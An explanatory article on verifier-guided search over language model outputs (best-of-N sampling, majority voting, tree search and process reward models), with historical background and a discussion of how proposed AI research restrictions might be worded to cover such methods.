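# Verifier-guided search and tree search under AI research restrictions

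## Search over model outputs, and why research restrictions reach it

Verifier-guided search methods get better answers from a language model without training it further. A program draws many candidate answers from the model, scores each one, and either returns the best or builds on the most promising. The underlying search algorithms are decades older than language models, and engineers also use them to schedule aircraft, plan road routes and automate theorem proving. Some proposals to halt or slow AI would restrict research as well as chips and training runs, on the grounds that a better method can make AI more capable even when nobody trains a larger model. Anyone drafting such a restriction has to decide whether it should cover search over language model outputs and, if so, how to word it so that it doesn't also cover much of computer science.

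### Generating, scoring and selecting

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until a marker for the end of the answer comes up. This is inference: running a trained model to get outputs, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

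p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Because a model samples its output randomly, a second run may give a different answer. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, ten independent runs have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct answer. The extra runs help only if there is a way to identify a correct answer among the ten.

A verifier is anything that scores a candidate output, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker, a person, or a second neural network trained to predict whether an answer is correct. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates programmatic verifiers, which check an answer by fixed rules, from learned ones, which approximate correctness and are only as reliable as their training. A learned verifier is called an outcome reward model if it scores a finished answer,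 and a process reward model (PRM) if it scores each step of a solution.

The same paper treats all the methods in this area as ways of allocating limited computation across a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token or a step of reasoning, and each leaf is a finished answer. The whole tree is too large to generate, so a method has to choose which parts to explore. It can follow one path and let the model reason for longer, but then there are no other candidates to choose from, and an early mistake is hard to escape. It can generate N complete answers independently and return the one that the verifier scores highest, which is best-of-N sampling. Or it can score unfinished answers, drop the weak ones and extend the strong ones, which is tree search. Best-of-N and tree search are both forms of inference-time search, which means using extra computation at inference to generate,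 score and select among candidates.

Tree search repeats a short loop. The program selects a partial solution from its list, uses the model to generate several possible next steps, scores the results, and updates the list, setting aside any complete solutions. It stops when it has used up its budget of tokens, verifier calls or time. If the program discards every partial solution that leads to the right answer, further search can't recover it. Discarding a partial solution is safe only when a failed check rules out every possible completion. For example, a Sudoku grid with two sevens in one row can't be completed correctly. Learned verifiers can seldom guarantee that a partial solution has no correct completion.

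The benefit of search depends heavily on the verifier. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems built on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses the next branch to explore based on the average results of earlier trials and how rarely each branch has been tried. They find that reported gains over always choosing the most likely token are routinely 10 to 40% in mathematics and programming, where a numerical check or a set of tests can settle whether an answer is right. The gains are usually marginal for open-ended tasks with no checkable answer. More search can make answers worse when the verifier tracks correctness poorly.

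Wei and colleagues also distinguish search from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Both use scores, but reinforcement learning uses them to change the model's weights, which has a lasting effect, while search uses them only to guide work on one problem. A developer can easily move from search to training, though, by saving the solutions a search finds and training a model on them.

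### The same loop before language models

In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described the simplest form of the pattern, generate-and-test, in which a program produces possible solutions one after another until one passes the test that defines the problem. They argued that for a machine with limited resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". By then researchers had several rules for making that choice, each from work on a different practical problem.

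Ailsa Land and Alison Doig developed branch and bound at the London School of Economics while working for British Petroleum on a planning problem in which some quantities had to be whole numbers. According to Land's recollections in LSE's *Professor Ailsa Land*, they persuaded the company to let them develop a general algorithm and try it on smaller, well-known problems. They had no computer and did this with "a large program of desk computing". The method first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the easier problem that remains. If the answer calls for two and a half tankers, the problem splits into two branches, one with at most two tankers and one with at least three. The solution to each branch's easier problem is a bound, because no whole-number plan in that branch can beat it. If the planner already has a whole-number plan costing £90,000 and no plan in one branch can cost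 less than £95,000, the planner can discard that branch without examining the plans in it.

Cook (2012) traces the components of branch and bound to a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who left it to the person doing the calculation to decide how to use them. Land and Doig published an automatic version in 1960. According to *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023), it is still the only available method for general mixed-integer linear programs. Many industrial scheduling problems take this form, including planning crew rosters, running production lines and switching power stations on and off.

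Eight years later came A* (pronounced "A star"). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, had in mind the routing of telephone traffic, mazes, the layout of circuit boards and mechanical theorem proving, and they explained the method with roads between cities. For each place n that the search has reached, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

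where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. It always extends the place with the smallest f. If one town lies 120 km along and 80 km from the goal in a straight line, its f is 200; another, 90 km along with 130 km to go, has an f of 220 and must wait. No road is shorter than the straight line, so h never exceeds the true remaining distance, and the three authors proved that under this condition A* is certain to find a shortest route. Route planners still build on the idea. Automated theorem provers work in a related way, keeping a queue of derived formulas and taking up next the one that a scoring rule ranks best.

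Speech recognition had to do without the guarantee because an enormous number of word sequences might match a few seconds of sound. Harpy, the system in Bruce Lowerre's thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), followed only a few of the best paths in parallel and abandoned the rest. This technique is now called beam search. It is fast, but it can permanently discard the right sentence if the opening sounds match badly.

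Language model researchers adopted these algorithms with few changes. As Hariri and colleagues describe them, beam search keeps the K best partial answers, best-first search extends the highest-scoring partial answer, and MCTS spreads its trials as it did in game playing, where it began. The new parts are the language model, which proposes the next steps, and the verifier, which supplies the score. Some of the systems that Wei and colleagues describe keep the sum from A* but replace h(n) with a trained network's estimate. That estimate can be too high, in which case the 1968 proof no longer applies.

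Because different fields use the same algorithm, an improvement made in one may carry over to another. Wei and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Masataro Asai, on choosing the next node faster in MCTS, among recent advances in the efficiency of tree search. Asai wrote it for classical planning, the old problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal, but their survey includes it alongside papers on language models.

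### Why a limit on training brings research with it

Plans to limit AI often start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A cap on training compute is attractive because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors may be able to find. But a fixed number of operations yields more capability every year. Suppose research halves the compute needed for a given level of capability each year. After three years, a developer at the cap can train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start.

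*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would both cap training and restrict research. Scher explains why in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). AI progress comes mainly from compute, data and algorithms, so if governments control only compute, data and algorithms will keep improving. Much research on algorithms also needs little compute. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers produced about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. Eight H100s cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars in 2025, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

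However, practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research showing that several of the most consequential innovations give different benefits at different training scales. A cap on compute alone would therefore slow some research on algorithms. The size of that slowdown is unknown, because nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

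In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Writers disagree about how much of this comes from better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation that still credits research in part: two years of accumulated work came to fruition at once, just as OpenAI resumed an increase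 in scale that it had earlier failed to carry out.

Pretraining loss does not capture what developers add afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The effect of search is harder to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in capabilities to a period when, within a few months, developers were scaling up inference compute, using more reinforcement learning and getting models to write out their reasoning. One index in that analysis showed no speed-up. It is based on a test that allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not aimed at such conditions. The result is also consistent with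 some of the improvement coming from more chances to retry and check work, but it cannot separate the two explanations.

Lorica also reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. The same incentive would apply to search, since best-of-N with an existing test suite needs no training run.

### Five ways to word a rule

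A drafter cannot tell from any of this which research to restrict. Scher puts that question outside the scope of his paper. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" AI, the current term for deliberately slowing it, would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is one of the more detailed attempts to define capabilities research. Dean and Larsen would have AI companies disclose how they divide their compute and cut the share that goes to capabilities research, in their example from 66% to 20%. That share would include experiments to improve algorithms and data, data generation, the training of more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. They concede that a crisp definition is hard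 and that there are many edge cases, but argue that the exact boundary matters little so long as a company cannot use the rest of its compute for work that raises capabilities a great deal. This may be enough for an auditor adding up a company's total, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to know whether a particular project is lawful.

A rule can go wrong for that researcher by covering research it was not aimed at or by missing research it was. For example, a ban on "tree search" aimed at language models might also stop work on railway timetables, while a laboratory could get around a ban that named only MCTS by switching to beam search and getting the same results. Narrowing the wording to fix the first problem tends to cause the second.

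Drafters have five basic ways to describe their target, and each sends an inspector to look for a different fact.

| Worded by | What an inspector has to establish | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Which method the researchers are studying | No one may do research on Monte Carlo tree search without a license. |
| Object | Which system they apply it to | No one may do research on ways to improve the output of general-purpose language models. |
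| Effect | How much capability the work adds | No one may develop a method that raises a model's score on an official set of tests by more than five points. |
| Scale | How much compute the work uses, or how large the model is | No one may run an experiment of more than 10²² FLOP without approval. |
| Purpose | What the work is for | No one may do research intended to produce a more capable general-purpose AI. |

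Real proposals mix them. Dean and Larsen, for instance, sort a company's computing by its effect on capabilities and then limit the amount, which is a matter of scale.

### Five test projects

The wordings are easier to compare against fixed cases. The following five projects are imaginary, though each resembles work that people do.

In **Project A**, a researcher proves a tighter bound on the number of trials a tree-search algorithm needs to converge on the best move, and tests the result only on board games. The proof concerns trees in general, and the work uses no language model.

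**Project B** is a planner for chemists. It starts from a molecule they want to make and works backward, reaction by reaction, to ingredients they can buy. It uses tree search to explore possible routes, and a small special-purpose network trained on known reactions suggests which route to try next.

**Project C** is an open-source software library that runs best-of-N sampling or tree search. It includes no model, so the user supplies both the generator and the scorer. These could be a frontier language model and a suite of programming tests, or a program that shuffles school timetables and another that counts the clashes.

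**Project D** is a process reward model for mathematics. A research group trains an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, to score each step of a solution. Others can then use the scores to guide a search.

In **Project E**, a frontier laboratory (one of the few companies that train the most capable models) searches over its current model's outputs, keeps the solutions that the verifier accepts, and trains its next model on them. The search runs at inference, so weights change only in the training that follows.

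## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest form of inference-time search, and the whole method fits in a few lines:

```
best_of_n(prompt, N):
    best = none
    best_score = −infinity
    repeat N times:
        answer = generate(prompt)
        score = verify(prompt, answer)
        if score > best_score:
            best = answer
            best_score = score
    return best
```

Here `generate` is one run of the model and `verify` is whatever scores its output. The runs are independent, so a developer with enough hardware can do them all at once. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the program returns any accepted answer, or nothing if there is none.

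### A right answer in the pool

Suppose each run gives a right answer with probability p. Then N independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.02 and N = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The user wants one answer, though, and something has to pick it. Take a checker that accepts every right answer and, by mistake, 1% of wrong ones. A hundred samples contain on average two right answers, both accepted, and 98 wrong ones, of which the checker accepts about one. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

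0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 67%

The checker accepts only one in a hundred wrong answers, but wrong answers are so common that they still make up a third of the answers it accepts.

Drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of returning a right answer. Let a be the probability that a sample is both right and accepted (0.02 here) and s the probability that it is accepted at all (0.0298). If the program picks at random among the accepted answers, it succeeds with probability

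(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor stays at 67%.

| Samples | Right answer in the pool | Right answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67.1% |

The checker is almost as good as a perfect one with ten samples, but with a thousand it is the only thing limiting the system. A checker that accepted one wrong answer in a thousand would raise that limit to 95%.

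The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. In data that Iyengar analyzed, Meta's small open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems from the MATH dataset on 27% of attempts on average. With p = 0.27, the formula gives 96% coverage after ten attempts. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how far coverage can rise with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. These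 results count a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer facing a new bug may not have tests that good.

Brown and colleagues found a much wider gap on mathematics problems with no automatic check. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but accuracy with the best of three common ways of choosing an answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The researchers also read 105 solutions that reached the right number on easier, school-level questions. Over 90% used valid reasoning, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to detect.

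### Majority voting

One of those three ways needs no verifier. The program draws N solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested this on four models with 40 samples per question, and arithmetic accuracy improved on all of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

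Voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. If 30% of samples reach the right answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones, the right answer wins. But if 40% of samples make the same mistake, the mistake wins, and more samples make that more certain. The *Guide*'s claim that accuracy always improves with N is therefore too strong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists worse results on hard tasks among the known limits of voting. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it is little use for essays.

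### Trained verifiers and over-optimization

A correct answer that appears only once in a hundred samples will lose a majority vote, so picking it out takes a verifier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard recipe for training one, along with the GSM8K dataset, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a language model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second language model to predict the label. On new problems, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score.

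With this verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that gave a single answer, roughly the same gain as from a thirtyfold increase in size. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. Faulty reasoning that happened to end at the right number was also labeled fully correct, a weakness that scoring each step is meant to fix.

Accuracy rose until the system was choosing among about 400 solutions, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain solutions that fool the verifier. A score depends on both the quality of the answer and the verifier's error, so taking the highest score selects for both. The top answer out of ten probably scored highest because it is good, but a pool of ten thousand will include some with an unusual feature that the verifier badly overrates, and one of these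 may come first. Taking a vote among the top-scoring solutions gave some protection. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for thousands of human judgments. They let one large reward model, the "gold" scorer, stand in for human raters, and trained smaller scorers to imitate its preferences. They then selected answers by a small scorer's marks and recorded the gold score of the winners. The gain in gold score over a single sample followed

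R = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from what the model ordinarily produces, and α and β are constants fitted to each small scorer. The gain grows until d reaches α/(2β) and then shrinks, even though the small scorer's scores keep rising. Because d depends on the logarithm of N, it grows slowly, from 2.4 at 1,000 samples to 3.2 at 60,000.

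Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, selecting from more answers would still improve quality, but by less than the scorer predicted. The errors must take some other form, such as being larger on unusual answers.

Training the scorer on more data delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained scorers on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of d², whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

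Under Iyengar's formula, the success rate with a pass/fail checker levels off as the number of samples grows, but never falls. Choosing the highest-scoring answer instead moves the success rate toward the share of top-scoring answers that are right, which may be higher or lower than average. Iyengar tested one score that combines many weak verifiers. It picked a right answer on 86 to 93% of MATH-500 problems, but on only about 43% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A single yes-or-no verdict from a language model reached 46 to 49% on GPQA.

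### Models that check their own answers

The model that generates the answers can also verify them, given a different instruction. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, drew 200 answers per question from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the model check each answer up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas, looked for errors and judged the solution right or wrong. They chose the answer with the best average verdict. When the leading answers were nearly tied and disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times.

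| Questions answered correctly | AIME 2024 (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Best of 200 by self-checking | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

On one problem from the AIME, an American school competition, 124 of the 200 samples gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct answer received an average self-checking score of 98%, compared with 36% for the most common answer.

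The lead over o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, is less certain than the table suggests, because each result is from a single run and the o1-preview figures are published ones. When the researchers ran o1-preview themselves, it scored lower on AIME but got 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, more than Gemini's 69%. The comparison with voting is more reliable because it uses the same model, although self-checking without the pairwise comparisons scored slightly lower than voting on MATH.

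On questions where at least one sample was right, Zhao and colleagues found that the model became better at finding it as the pool grew, although they had expected a larger pool to make the verifier's task harder. They attribute this to the larger pool containing more cleanly written solutions, which are easier to check. This need not contradict the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw, which began at around 400 samples, because Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200. The two studies also used very different verifiers.

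Full self-checking cost about $650 per AIME question, nearly all of it for checking. Discarding weak candidates in a quick first round cut that to about $200, and using a cheaper model for the checks cut it to $12.

Repeated checking helps only if the checks make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analyzed, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers, and taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority vote added as much as 4.8 percentage points. Hariri and colleagues also warn that such judges are biased by the order and length of the answers.

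Companies already sell parallel sampling. In 2025 OpenAI described the Pro version of GPT-5's reasoning model as the ordinary model run with a setting that uses parallel compute at inference. It treated safety tests of the ordinary model as a good guide to the Pro version and did not repeat them. Published benchmark scores may not show how much such a setting improves performance. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor, most coding scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials. These averages measure how often one attempt succeeds, so a model that succeeds half the time would score 50%, even though best-of-five with a perfect verifier would succeed 97% of the time.

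### Spending a sampling budget

Drawing more samples is not always worthwhile, even if the compute they use is ignored. Stroebl and colleagues used the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. They then assigned a penalty to each faulty program that the verifier accepted. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for a weak model with a high penalty. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the ordinary tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

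They also found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be faulty if they came from a weaker model. Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result, in which the tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Both can be true because a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that most of its accepted programs still work. A developer who changes the generator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

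Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a small trial on problems with known answers to estimate how difficulty varies and how often the verifier errs. It then chooses which models to sample, how many times, and how much checking to do. In each setting tested, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Using a verifier can also make results worse. When a software agent had only one attempt at each bug, filtering its answers through a verifier cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

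Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study systems with two verifiers: a score that uses few resources but is only a rough guide, and a check that uses more but is conclusive. If the developer knew how likely an answer with each score was to pass the check, the best policy would be to check only answers that score above a threshold. Suppose that generating and scoring an answer uses 1 unit of resources and checking it uses 10. One answer in ten gets a high score and passes half the time, while the others pass 1% of the time. Checking only the high scorers uses an average of 2 units per answer generated and verifies 5% of all generated answers, so it takes 40 units on average to get a verified answer. Checking everything takes about 186 units per verified answer.

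In practice nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and they differ from problem to problem. The three researchers' algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds. It generates a few answers, checks the highest scorers, and if none passes, tries again with a larger budget for generating and checking. They prove that its average cost is at most 154 times the ideal policy's, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Without some assumption like this, no algorithm can guarantee that its cost stays within a fixed multiple of the ideal policy's.

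The measured results were much better than that bound. ADAP used 2.9 times less compute than the smallest fixed budget that always succeeded on competition mathematics, and 5.5 times less on programming problems. The tests covered only problems for which the pool contained at least one correct answer, 27 in mathematics and 83 in programming. On a problem the model can't solve, ADAP would keep sampling until someone stopped it.

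### What a ban would have to forbid

The loop is Newell and Simon's generate-and-test, and the library in Project C can run it without a language model. Zhao and colleagues needed only ordinary requests to a model, not access to its weights. A rule against using the loop with language models would have to forbid asking a model the same question several times and keeping the best reply, which people do by hand whenever they regenerate an answer and choose the draft they prefer. A company that serves a model over the internet could look for hundreds of copies of one prompt, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

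Some verifiers, such as test suites and programs that compare an answer with a key, are ordinary software. A trained verifier like the one Cobbe and colleagues built is specific to language models, because it is a language model and learns from another model's outputs. An inspector could find its training run and weights. But a ban on research into trained verifiers would also stop work like that of Gao and colleagues, who studied how scorers fail, partly because such failures could make future AI systems dangerous. The ban would also miss self-checking, where the verifier is only instructions to an existing model.

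Results on how to allocate a sampling budget are the hardest to classify. Dughmi and colleagues prove a theorem about candidates from an unknown source, a score that takes few resources to compute, and a test that takes many. The theorem would apply equally well to a laboratory that ranks chemical compounds by computer before testing them. Iyengar's measurements are about language models, but the study generated no new model outputs. It reused samples that others had published and ran 80,403 programs on a local machine, so limits on computing power or model access would hardly have affected it.

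A rule that defines restricted research by its effect, such as a five-point limit on gains, would be hard to apply to best-of-N sampling because the gain depends on N and on the task. The same code added 40 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite with 250 samples, but less than one point on MATH when N went from 100 to 10,000. A researcher could stay under the limit in the published test, and a user could then exceed it by raising N. A rule that defines restricted research by its object, such as a ban on research into improving the output of general-purpose language models, fits best. It would cover the training recipe of Cobbe and colleagues, the checking instructions of Zhao and colleagues, Iyengar's measurements and the experiments of Dughmi and colleagues, but arguably not the theorem in the Dughmi paper.

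## Process reward models

Best-of-N sampling scores an answer only after it is finished, so a solution that went wrong in its second line uses as much compute as a correct one. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so a search program can drop a bad solution early and a person can find where the reasoning failed.

### Labeling the steps

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model fine-tuned on solutions with a label on each step. Developers normally treat each line or paragraph as a step. Step labels are harder to get than labels for final answers, because a program can compare a final answer with a key but can't easily tell whether one step follows from the one before.

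The first PRMs used human labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before it counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as the PRM800K dataset. They mostly chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since each of these had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label worth about 2.6 ordinary ones.

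Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, a second model continues the solution from that point several times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. The team used hard labels and eight continuations to label about 440,000 solutions. With four continuations, hard labels matched human labels on 86% of 160 steps. More continuations made them less accurate, probably because a bad step had more chances to end at the right number.

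These labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A mistake that the model usually repairs later gets a good label, and a sound step in a very hard problem gets a bad one if every continuation fails.

Training is the same with either kind of label. After each step, the model predicts "good" or "bad". If r is the probability it gives to "good" and y is the label (1 for good, 0 for bad), the loss for that step is

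−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Training lowers the sum of these losses, which penalize confident mistakes most. The trained PRM can score all the steps of a solution in a single pass.

### Turning step scores into one score

To compare whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. The choice of method can change the winner:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
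| Solution 1 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Solution 2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two solutions nearly tie when ranked by the product of their step scores. Solution 2 ranks clearly higher by the minimum score, because Solution 1 has one very doubtful step and a single error is enough to ruin a proof. Solution 1 ranks higher by the score of the last step.

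Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product also penalizes length, since ten steps at 0.95 each give only 0.60. Using the last score makes more sense for a PRM trained on sampled continuations. Each of its scores estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point, so the last one takes the whole solution into account.

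In practice the difference can be small. When Lightman and colleagues chose the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, they got 78.2% of MATH problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

### Do step labels help?

Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison of step labels with outcome labels, using GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They drew 96 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model. Majority voting gave a wrong answer on 22.3% of problems, an outcome reward model on 14.8%, and a PRM on 14.1%. They also had people check solutions with correct answers for wrong steps. One such solution, from another of their models, correctly gave the answer as 12 face masks but claimed that "there are 2 days in a day". Among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% contained a wrong step with voting, 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the PRM, though the annotators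 disagreed too often for the last two figures to show a real difference.

The outcome model did so well because it had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad conduct can lead to a good result more often.

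Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels, using a GPT-4 base model, harder problems and far more labels. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions gave 72.9% accuracy with the PRM, 63.8% with the outcome model and 61.3% with voting. Because the two scorers had different training data, the researchers also ran a controlled test, using their large PRM to label the same solutions by step and by outcome, then training small scorers on each set of labels. The scorers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier near-tie came from comparing a few step labels with many outcome labels.

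Even this PRM accepted some plausible errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The model's solution counted five ways to swap balls of the same color and answered 1/6. It overlooked that Bob has two balls of the color Alice moved, which makes the answer 1/3.

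*Math-Shepherd* showed that the method works without human labels, but its gains were smaller. With 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B to choose from, voting got 45.4% of MATH problems right, an outcome model 45.3% and the PRM 47.0%. Summing the PRM's scores across solutions with the same final answer raised its result to 48.1%. A PRM much smaller than the generator did worse than voting.

How well a PRM works also depends on the model whose solutions it scores. Wang and colleagues got better results with their automatic labels than with PRM800K. They attribute this partly to their larger dataset and partly to PRM800K containing solutions from GPT-4, while they were scoring solutions from Llama models. They also used a PRM to train Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with one answer per problem. When the same PRM then chose among the trained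 model's solutions, accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 42.3% when the answer was chosen by vote.

### Steering a beam search

All these experiments scored finished solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used a PRM to guide beam search while the model was still writing. With a budget of 16 and a branching factor of 4, their procedure works like this:

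1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each of those, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and branching until the solutions are finished, or for at most 40 rounds.
5. It adds up the scores of finished solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

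On MATH, with Google's PaLM 2 model, beam search was much better than best-of-N at small sampling budgets but often worse at large ones. The decline came from easy problems, where the model already wrote mostly good solutions and further search favored ones that the PRM overrated, such as solutions padded with repetitive steps or cut down to one or two. Beam search kept its advantage on harder problems, though no method made much progress on the hardest fifth. Lookahead search, which writes a few steps ahead before scoring each branch, generally did worst at the same budget. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-N while using a quarter of the samples (16 instead of 64).

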